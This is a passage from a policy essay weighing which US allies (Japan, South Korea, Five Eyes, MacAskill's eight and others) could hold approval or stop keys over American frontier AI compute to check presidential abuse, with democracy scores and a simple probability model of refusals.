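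That restraint depends on the leader being weak, and Takaichi is currently strong. The LDP won 316 of the 465 lower house seats in the early election she called for February 2026. Because the party holds more than two-thirds of the seats, the lower house can pass most laws even if the upper house rejects them. Japan's Supreme Court can strike down laws, but it has used that power just over a dozen times since 1947. In 2016 Takaichi, then communications minister, said the government could order broadcasters off the air if they repeatedly ignored a rule on political fairness.

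The LDP wants to add a clause on emergency powers to Japan's constitution. This does not amount to an attack on democracy. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, and the text has not changed since it took effect in 1947. But Japan's courts and opposition have not had to stop a prime minister who abused such powers. Japan is probably less likely than South Korea to produce a leader like Yoon, though it is harder to say how well it would deal with one.

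Each house of the Diet has an eight-member board that reviews how ministers use the 2013 secrecy law. Board members already see some classified material and could review the decisions of a Japanese keyholder, although they can only make recommendations.

### Living under American protection

About 55,000 American troops are based in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so each relies on an American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. If war broke out in Korea, an American general would take operational control of most South Korean forces.

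The argument against giving Japan and South Korea keys is that a president could press them to sign by hinting that he might withdraw troops, and a government within range of North Korean artillery would sign. The president could also wait for a crisis. Suppose each ally has a one in ten chance of wrongly signing in quiet times, but a one in two chance when it fears an attack. If a run needs both signatures, waiting raises the president's chance from 1 per cent to 25 per cent. He could even help cause the crisis by moving forces away.

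Japan already has something like an approval key over the US bases on its soil. In notes attached to the 1960 treaty, the United States agreed to consult Tokyo before it brought in nuclear weapons or launched combat operations from Japan. The two governments have never formally held such a consultation. In 2010 a panel appointed by Japan's foreign minister found that Japanese negotiators had secretly agreed in 1960 to waive the requirement if fighting resumed in Korea.

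Petrie's chip design would make a secret waiver harder. Each licence is valid only for a freshly generated random number, so a government could not sign licences years in advance. It could still set a computer to sign every request automatically, or hand over its private signing key. Inspectors from other keyholders would have to check that a person was making each decision.

Both governments gave way to American pressure over trade in 2025. In July Japan accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Under a memorandum the two countries signed in September, the US president chooses the projects and Japan has 45 working days to provide the money. If Japan declines, he may raise the tariff. South Korea promised $350 billion for similar treatment. It bargained hard over the terms, arguing that the sum would drain its foreign currency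 reserves, and in October it got the cash portion down to $200 billion, with no more than $20 billion due in any year. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise South Korea's tariff to 25 per cent because its National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed for the deal.

Japan and South Korea kept more distance from the war with Iran. In March 2026 Trump said he wanted both, among other countries, to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz, through which most of their oil passes. Neither promised any. Takaichi went to the White House and explained what Japanese law allowed, which helped her decline without a quarrel, much as the Bundestag rule helped Merz. The United States moved forces from both countries to the Middle East. When it took air-defence weapons out of South Korea, Lee said that his government had objected but could not impose its will.

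Countries in the position of Japan and South Korea do sometimes refuse American demands. From 2019 Trump demanded about $5 billion a year towards the cost of American troops in South Korea, roughly five times what Seoul was paying. President Moon Jae-in held out for more than a year, even after the American command put about 4,000 of its Korean employees on unpaid leave. He settled with the Biden administration for an increase of about 14 per cent.

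Moon could refuse to pay and wait for an American election, whereas a keyholder would be refusing a president who might not intend to hold another election. But, like Australia, the keyholder could not count on such a president to keep his promises.

### Whether chips would help them refuse

If South Korea withheld high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the damage would come sooner than if the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines, because processor makers use up HBM every week. Once stocks ran out, Micron's 18 per cent share would be nearly all the remaining supply, and Micron has already sold much of what it can make.

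Like a Dutch embargo, this would do little against a coup already under way. It would be most useful earlier, while allies were negotiating over whether to have keys.

Japan and South Korea have the legal means to hold keys over US frontier AI compute, though neither designed its laws for that purpose. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US allies can generally add chip technology to their control lists on their own. In 2023 Japan did so, using a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. According to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026), Washington had to persuade Tokyo to do it, and some Japanese policymakers feared provoking Beijing. To restrict sales to the United States, Tokyo would first have to remove the country from a list of 42 preferred destinations.

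Washington has stronger tools than Tokyo or Seoul. CSIS explains that US export controls extend to foreign products made with American technology. A rule issued in December 2024 covers foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and it defines "American chip" so broadly that practically every chip in the world qualifies. South Korean memory factories use American machines, and Samsung and SK hynix also need US permission to equip their plants in China. In January 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told foreign memory makers that they could build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff. Building more there would reduce the supply that their home governments can withhold.

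Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists other ways Washington could retaliate, including setting conditions on processor sales and applying pressure through security ties. Washington could hold up the roughly 27,500 Nvidia processors that a Japanese national project plans to use to develop AI for robots. Brookings argues that allies should not treat their chip industries as instruments of pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint.

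Leicht was blunter after the June cut-off, when he told Axios that no other country was strong enough in data centres or chip production to make Washington reconsider (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The cut-off partly supports him. South Korea's memory chips were as scarce as they have ever been, and the White House still cut off its companies along with everyone else's. But no government threatened to withhold anything, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded to a threat. Nam reported calls in Seoul for South Korea to start using its place in the chip industry as leverage (*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, 2026).

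Japan hinted at such leverage earlier, in May 2025, when its finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said that the country's holdings of more than $1 trillion in American government bonds could be used as a bargaining tool in the tariff talks. Two days later he said Japan was not considering selling them.

Acting together would be safer than acting alone, but Washington may object to that too. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Officials aimed it mainly at a Chinese organisation, but the same wording could easily cover a group of allies agreeing on terms for keys.

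### Quarrels between Tokyo and Seoul

Japan and South Korea have each faced more chip pressure from the other than from the United States. Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and in 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labourers. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese firms, and it soon removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Japan cited security concerns, but most observers saw the measures as retaliation for the court ruling.

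The controls did not stop production. Japan kept granting licences, and South Korean firms found other suppliers for some of the chemicals, although Digital Today reports that they still depend on Japan for the most advanced materials. South Korea responded to the controls by announcing that it would end the 2016 agreement on military secrets. Under heavy American pressure, it suspended the decision hours before the agreement was due to expire. The two governments mended relations in 2023, and Lee and Takaichi have continued to meet regularly despite their different politics.

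If Japan and South Korea both held keys, a new quarrel between them could lead one to block a run that the other wanted. Two quarrelling allies could not stop anything under MacAskill's founders' rule, but they might in a scheme with only three or four keyholders.

Japan and South Korea's mistrust of each other could also be useful, because a US president cannot assume that Seoul will follow Tokyo's lead, as he might with two governments that rely on the same intelligence. He could still pressure both at once by threatening to withdraw the US troops that protect them.

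Giving a key to only one of Japan and South Korea would be a mistake. South Korean voters would resent a Japanese veto over technology that runs on South Korean memory chips, and Japan would be unlikely to accept a South Korean veto. If both held keys, Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out to keep China interested, would be the only major Asian supplier without one.

### How Beijing might respond

China could also try to influence how Japan and South Korea used their keys. It would usually want them to delay American models or reveal what those models could do, whereas the American president would want them to sign.

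South Korea has already experienced this kind of pressure. In 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, and China complained that the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the site, and stopped group tours to South Korea. South Korea kept the system, but in October 2017 it said publicly that it did not intend to accept any more THAAD batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with Japan and the United States. Beijing could demand similar assurances about a key.

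Relations between Japan and China have been bad since November 2025, when Takaichi suggested that Japan's armed forces could become involved if China attacked Taiwan. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that from 8 September Chinese importers of dichlorosilane, a Japanese chemical that chipmakers use to lay down thin films, had to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent. China has also restricted exports to Japanese firms of goods with military uses. Japan's toolmakers depend less on Chinese customers than they did. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Chinese customers provided 50 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the second quarter of 2024 and 27 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

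Takaichi has not withdrawn the remark. This is better evidence that Japan would resist Beijing than that it would resist Washington, because Japan would call on the United States for help if the dispute with China turned violent.

China might not oppose the scheme itself. Its leaders have reason to fear an American president with unchecked control of the strongest AI, and might prefer that somebody could restrain him. They would probably object more to the membership, particularly Japan's, and call the arrangement another alliance against China. If no single ally could block a run, China would have much less to gain from bullying one. The keyholders could also agree in advance to treat economic punishment of one as a matter for all of them, so that South Korea would not face it alone, as it did in 2017.

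## Comparing possible groups of keyholders

No single ally passes all four tests, so the practical choice is between groups of allies. A group's value depends on how many members must refuse before a run stops, and on whether the same threat would intimidate them all.

### Democracy scores

Of the four tests, only democratic resilience is measured every year. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to rate hundreds of features of political life. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. Freedom House, a non-profit organisation in Washington, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100.

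The V-Dem figures in the table come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The trend column shows whether V-Dem found a substantial and statistically significant change in its index since 2015.

| Country | V-Dem, end of 2025 | V-Dem trend since 2015 | Freedom House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | No clear change | 97 |
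| Sweden | 0.85 | No clear change | 99 |
| Finland | 0.81 | No clear change | 100 |
| France | 0.80 | No clear change | 89 |
| Australia | 0.79 | No clear change | 94 |
| New Zealand | 0.79 | No clear change | 99 |
| Germany | 0.78 | No clear change | 95 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | No clear change | 97 |
| Spain | 0.74 | No clear change | 91 |
| South Korea | 0.74 | Up | 83 |
| Canada | 0.74 | No clear change | 97 |
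| Japan | 0.73 | No clear change | 96 |
| Britain | 0.69 | No clear change | 92 |
| United States | 0.57 | Down | 81 |
| Hungary | 0.32 | Down | 65 |
| Turkey | 0.11 | Down | 32 |

The order of the first thirteen countries means little. V-Dem gives each score a margin of about 0.05 either way, so the margin on the difference between two countries is about 0.07, which is as large as the gap between France and Japan. The organisations also disagree. V-Dem puts France well above Britain, while Freedom House puts Britain slightly above France. Freedom House rates South Korea only two points better than the United States, but the gap in V-Dem's scores is wide. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index, as Democracy Without Borders summarises it, ranks Canada ninth in the world, while V-Dem ranks it 23rd.

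Nord and colleagues also sort countries into classes. They put Britain, Canada and the United States in the second class, "electoral democracies", although Canada has the same score as Spain and South Korea, which are in the first, "liberal democracies". In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between the classes arbitrary. A treaty that gave keys only to V-Dem's liberal democracies would exclude Britain, the ally Washington trusts most.

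The American case shows how little a good score predicts. At the end of 2024 the United States scored 0.75, higher than Canada, Spain, South Korea, Japan or Britain does now. Over the next year its score fell to 0.57, the largest annual fall in its history, mainly because experts thought the media had become less free and Congress had stopped holding the president to account. Freedom House recorded a smaller drop, of three points, to the lowest American score since it began publishing scores out of 100 in 2002. V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds them, so its American score does not yet reflect the midterms of November 2026. Hungary's score also predates the election that Orbán lost in April.

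Past falls give a rough idea of the risk. Nord and colleagues count only 35 one-year falls larger than the American one since 1789, or 0.14 per cent of yearly records. If that rate applied to eight allies for ten years, the chance of at least one such fall would be about 11 per cent. The true risk could be higher, since many of those records belong to autocracies that had little room to fall. It could be lower, because military coups caused most of the recent falls and none of the likelier keyholders has had a coup for decades.

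Roughly 70 per cent of the slides towards autocracy in the current worldwide wave later reversed, frequently around the end of the first electoral cycle. A treaty should therefore suspend a failing keyholder and let it return if it recovers, instead of expelling it. Suspension would have to come early, because V-Dem now lists 44 countries as sliding towards autocracy, and 15 of the 28 that started as democracies no longer are. Of the 44 governments, 32 have censored the media, while only about half have interfered with elections or weakened checks on the executive, so a rule that waited for a rigged election would act late.

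Making suspension automatic would be a mistake, however. Britain joined V-Dem's list this year, largely because its score for freedom of expression and the media had fallen to its lowest in decades. Freedom House lowered Britain's separate score for internet freedom but left its overall score unchanged at 92. A treaty tied to V-Dem's list would still have suspended the British key. It would be safer to let the other allied keyholders decide by majority vote, without the US, using the scores as one piece of evidence.

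None of these figures measures independence from Washington. Spain, with a score of 0.74, closed its airspace to aircraft attacking Iran, while Germany, with 0.78, set no limits on American bases. Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003. Democracy scores are a good reason to refuse keys to low-scoring countries, but they are weak evidence that a high-scoring government would ever use its key against a US president.

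### Five groups on the four tests

The ratings below are judgements based on how each government has behaved, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower. In the last column, "high" is bad because it means that leaving out everyone else would do a lot of damage.

| Group | Trust with secrets | Democratic resilience | Independence from Washington | Cost of excluding others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
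| Britain alone | High | Medium | Low | High |
| The four other Five Eyes members | High | High | Medium | High |
| MacAskill's eight allies | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| NATO by consensus | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Japan | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Giving a key to Britain alone is the easiest arrangement to negotiate. But a single leadership contest could change Britain's attitude, and a US president would need to intimidate only one government. The arrangement would be most useful as a trial to learn how long a signature takes and what information a keyholder needs.

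A group made up of America's four Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would keep most of Britain's advantage on secrets. It would also include New Zealand, which gave up its American defence guarantee rather than change its nuclear policy, and Canada, whose government has publicly broken with Washington. The group's weakness is that all four members depend on the same American intelligence.

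MacAskill's eight include the suppliers of memory chips, wafers and chipmaking machines, so Washington would have a material reason to keep the bargain. The drawback is secrecy. American officials have doubts about how Japan protects its networks and about South Korea's largest mobile carrier, and Dutch intelligence services now withhold some information from the United States. Three of the eight, Germany, Japan and South Korea, have also shown little willingness to openly confront a US president.

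NATO rates well on independence only because any one of 31 allies could block a run, and a stop key that required consensus would be nearly useless. It rates low on resilience because consensus gives the worst government in the alliance as much power as any other.

The fifth group's members were chosen because they depend on Washington in different ways. Britain relies on it for missiles and intelligence, Canada for an export market, and Japan for military protection. Washington has some leverage over the Netherlands through ASML and the least over France. A president who wanted four of the five signatures would have to find several effective threats and carry them out at the same time.

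France and the Netherlands would also see less than Britain and Canada do. American negotiators might suggest that British and Canadian officials examine each secret run and report a finding to the other three keyholders. That would protect the secrets, but the three would be approving runs on the word of two governments that Washington can pressure through intelligence sharing. A better compromise would let every keyholder ask its own questions and refuse if the answers were inadequate, as New Zealand does with warships.

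### How many allies would refuse

A simple model helps to compare the groups. Its probabilities are invented, so it is useful only for showing which features of a group matter.

Suppose eight allies hold approval keys and it takes four refusals to block a run, as under MacAskill's founders' rule. Each ally would refuse an abusive request with probability *p*, and each decides independently. The chance that the group blocks the abuse is the chance of four or more refusals:

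P(block) = Σ C(8, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)⁸⁻ʲ, for *j* = 4 to 8

Here C(8, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* allies out of eight. The group blocks the abuse with a probability of about 0.83 at *p* = 0.6 and about 0.19 at *p* = 0.3. The probability drops because eight allies who each have a 0.6 chance of refusing produce 4.8 refusals on average, more than the four needed to block the abuse, while at 0.3 they produce only 2.4.

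If the eight allies always make the same choice, the group blocks the abuse with probability *p*, as a single ally would. This lowers the chance of blocking it from 0.83 to 0.6 for allies inclined to refuse, but raises it from 0.19 to 0.3 for timid allies, because one ally's refusal would bring the other seven with it. Eight independent allies with a threshold of four protect against abuse as well as one ally when *p* is just under 0.4, and less well when *p* is lower.

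The number of refusals needed to block a run therefore matters at least as much as which allies hold keys. If three refusals were enough, the same eight timid allies would block an abusive run 45 per cent of the time. If each ally mistakenly refuses one legitimate run in ten, the chance of wrongly blocking such a run would rise only from 0.5 to 4 per cent.

The next table applies the model to all five groups. In one column, each ally starts with a 0.6 chance of refusing, and the president then threatens to cut off Five Eyes intelligence. The threat reduces the chance to 0.1 for Five Eyes members and leaves it at 0.6 for the other allies.

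| Group | Refusals needed to block | Abuse blocked, *p* = 0.6 | Abuse blocked, *p* = 0.3 | Abuse blocked after the intelligence threat | Legitimate run wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain alone | 1 of 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| The four other Five Eyes members | 2 of 4 | 82% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| MacAskill's eight | 4 of 8 | 83% | 19% | 27% | 0.5% |
| MacAskill's eight, lower threshold | 3 of 8 | 95% | 45% | 60% | 4% |
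| NATO by consensus | 1 of 31 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| The mixed five | 2 of 5 | 91% | 47% | 70% | 8% |

The Five Eyes group looks as strong as MacAskill's eight until the president makes his threat, and then it almost stops working. The mixed five lose only Britain and Canada to the same threat. This comparison favours the mixed group, since the threat is aimed at what the Five Eyes members have in common. If a tariff threat frightened only Canada and Japan, the two groups would have nearly the same chance of blocking the president, at 68 per cent for the Five Eyes members and 70 per cent for the mixed five. The mixed group's advantage is a much better worst case from a single kind of threat. But a president who frightened all five of its members at once would cut their chance of blocking him to 8 per cent.

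The model assumes that an ally fails by giving in. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider the case where the leaders want to share in the abuse. They suppose that any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses. If four democratic leaders had to cooperate to make an AI project autocratic, the chance that all four had such impulses would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

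That calculation also treats the leaders as independent. A reader commented on the essay that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, and urged designers to guard against failures that happen together. V-Dem's evidence that countries have tended to slide towards autocracy in waves supports this worry. A movement that brought an aspiring autocrat to power in Washington could easily have allies in office in two or three other capitals. Choosing countries with different party systems and election dates would reduce that risk but not remove it.

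### Why one ally should not hold a stop key alone

A larger group can be more dangerous than a smaller one if its members hold stop keys, which let each of them shut down a cluster without asking the others. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 5 per cent chance of misusing that power over the life of the scheme. The chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent with four allies (1 − 0.95⁴), 34 per cent with eight, and 80 per cent with all 31 other NATO members.

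Requiring two allies to act together reduces the risk to 1.4 per cent with four keyholders and 5.7 per cent with eight. If three of eight must act, it is 0.6 per cent. With approval keys, by contrast, adding allies makes abuse harder, as long as the number of refusals needed does not rise in step with the membership.

Keyholders could also misuse their keys together. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, all its allies lost access on the same day. Eight governments with stop keys would have had the same grievance and domestic pressure, and an obvious way to retaliate together, so requiring three holders to act jointly might not have restrained them. This is another reason to settle access in a separate agreement.

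With expiring licences, the same threshold can apply to both approving a run and stopping it. On these numbers, three refusals out of eight would be a reasonable threshold. But wrongly refusing to renew a licence does more harm than wrongly refusing to approve one, because people already depend on a running cluster. This strengthens the case for Aarne and Petrie's fallback permissions.

### Who is left out

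Any of these groups would leave out most of humanity. By V-Dem's count, 26 per cent of the world's people live in democracies of any kind and 7 per cent in liberal democracies. MacAskill's nine exclude India, Taiwan, China, and all of Africa and Latin America. The Five Eyes group would look like an English-speaking club, since its members are Britain and four of its former colonies.

The exclusions have different justifications. China, with 9 points out of 100 from Freedom House and 0.04 from V-Dem, fails any test of democratic resilience. India is a harder case because it has almost 1.5 billion people and belongs to Pax Silica, so Washington trusts it with part of the AI supply chain. But V-Dem gives it 0.26 and classes it as an autocracy that holds elections, while Freedom House gives it 62 and rates it "partly free". Taiwan scores slightly higher than Britain on both indices, with 0.70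 from V-Dem and 93 from Freedom House. Excluding it would have to be justified by its relations with Beijing or its dependence on American protection, not by the quality of its democracy.

One objection to a small club is that it would lack legitimacy, because a few governments would decide whether the most powerful technology in the world could run, and the billions of people affected would have no say. Excluding countries could also be dangerous. MacAskill and Hadshar think an AI project strong enough to dominate other countries could drive those left out to steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres.

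Allies left out of the group could do harm by milder means. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build a rival "Airbus for AGI" or to race faster with fewer precautions, and that they might buy as many chips as they could. France's anger over the AUKUS submarine deal suggests how Germany or South Korea might react to being left out.

Being denied a key matters less to a country than being denied a share in an AI project. A country without a key loses no models or income because of the keys, and it benefits as much as any keyholder if they keep an American president from seizing power. Countries without keys would have reason to complain mainly if keyholders traded their signatures for private advantages, such as cheaper chips or first access to a new model. Publishing the reasons for each refusal to sign, with secrets removed, would let them check whether this was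 happening.

There are three main replies to the charge of exclusion, some stronger than others. The first is to give outsiders benefits. Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that agree not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and 10 per cent of the project's equity. Half of the equity would be split equally among countries and half by population. If every eligible country accepted, India would own about 1 per cent of the project, roughly half of an average founding ally's stake. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

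A scheme that only put keys on American clusters would have no equity to distribute. The US government could still guarantee outsiders access and sovereignty, but they would have to trust it to keep its promise. Keyholders could make the promise more credible by agreeing to refuse any deployment that broke it, which would give outsiders some protection without giving them a vote.

Letting countries join later is easier to promise, and it gives governments such as India's a reason to improve their scores, but it becomes harder to carry out as the group grows. If three refusals are enough to block a run, moving from eight allies to ten raises the chance of blocking a legitimate run from 4 to 7 per cent, so the United States would probably demand a higher threshold with each new member. Negotiators should agree in advance how the threshold will change. Otherwise, every existing keyholder would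 have a reason to keep newcomers out.

MacAskill and Hadshar's third answer is to make the first arrangement temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate. They argue that nobody knows how to govern a world with AI far beyond human ability, and that people will design something better after thinking longer with the help of such AI. This is sensible for a project that might become a kind of world government. It is less reassuring to outsiders, because those who held power under the interim terms would write the permanent ones.

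MacAskill and Hadshar also defend restricting control to democracies. They write that Washington would never accept a global vote, and that the gain from one would be small compared with avoiding rule by a single person. A coalition might represent hundreds of millions of people, so including all eight billion would multiply the number represented by about ten, while moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies it by a hundred million. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Among the countries likely to join an AI coalition, the figure was 31 per cent.

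The argument by orders of magnitude works better for keys than for a project that shapes the future directly, because a keyholder can only stop something. A few honest keyholders are enough to stop a coup, whomever else they represent. The survey is weaker support because it measures what citizens told pollsters, while the danger comes from leaders. Also, 31 per cent is still almost a third of the people whose governments would hold the keys.

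Keys also avoid the problem of how to weight countries' votes. MacAskill and Hadshar want votes weighted by country, because equal votes would make each citizen of a small country count for far more than each American. They also want the weights fixed in advance, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital citizens. New Zealand's key would count as much as Japan's. That would be unfair if keys were meant to represent citizens, but it is harmless in a safeguard because New Zealand could not block anything without other keyholders.

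### Middle powers with their own AI

Some writers would rather make allies less dependent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. Its 29 contributors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government, so the plan has some appeal in countries that MacAskill's list leaves out.

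Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI exposes its data to a foreign power, which could also restrict or cut off the service. A country that limits its use of AI to avoid this falls behind economically, scientifically and militarily. Open-weight models reduce the dependence, but they trail the best closed models, and governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough. Separate national champions would duplicate costs and still lag. They conclude that only a joint project could be both competitive and independent.

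Their case for feasibility is partly that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Computing power is the larger obstacle. By their figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in AI clusters in October 2025, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. They expected five European "gigafactories" to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027.

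That schedule has slipped. Brookings reports that the European Commission did not open the tender for up to seven gigafactories until 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money, down from an original goal of €20 billion. A large data centre in Germany takes about 42 months from approval to first operation, so few of these sites are likely to be running in 2027.

The cost of catching up is also uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. At the same growth rate, it would reach about $37 billion in 2030. MacAskill's figure for the end of the decade is $1 trillion, and Leicht's plan for a coalition without the United States would cost $500 billion over four years. A group of rich countries could easily afford $37 billion, though current American spending makes that estimate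 look optimistic. The larger sums would require something close to wartime finance.

Brookings therefore recommends a smaller effort, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool some large training runs, testing and computing power. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the system. Governments would commit to buying from one another, keep shared stocks of processors and maintain the ability to move work between suppliers. The aim is to survive a cut-off without trying to match the leading American models.

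A fallback coalition model some months behind the frontier could help other countries defend their networks, but it would not give anyone a say over what ran in the United States or stop an American president from using clusters in Texas to seize power. It would also give Washington a competitor, which could lead developers to spend less time on safety.

It would help a system of keys indirectly, and possibly a lot, because an ally that can keep its hospitals and intelligence services running on its own AI has less to lose by refusing to sign. In the model above, raising each of eight allies' chance of refusing an abusive run from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the group's chance of blocking it from 19 to 83 per cent. At 0.3, the best of the other groups reaches only 47 per cent, apart from NATO by consensus, which would also block nearly every legitimate run. The allies could become that much bolder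 with a model below the frontier, as long as it could keep those services running through a dispute with the United States.

A coalition with its own large clusters would have to decide who could stop them, because a prime minister or project director could misuse them too. It could offer the United States one of the keys. American negotiators would find foreign keys over US compute easier to defend in Congress if the United States got a key of real value in return.
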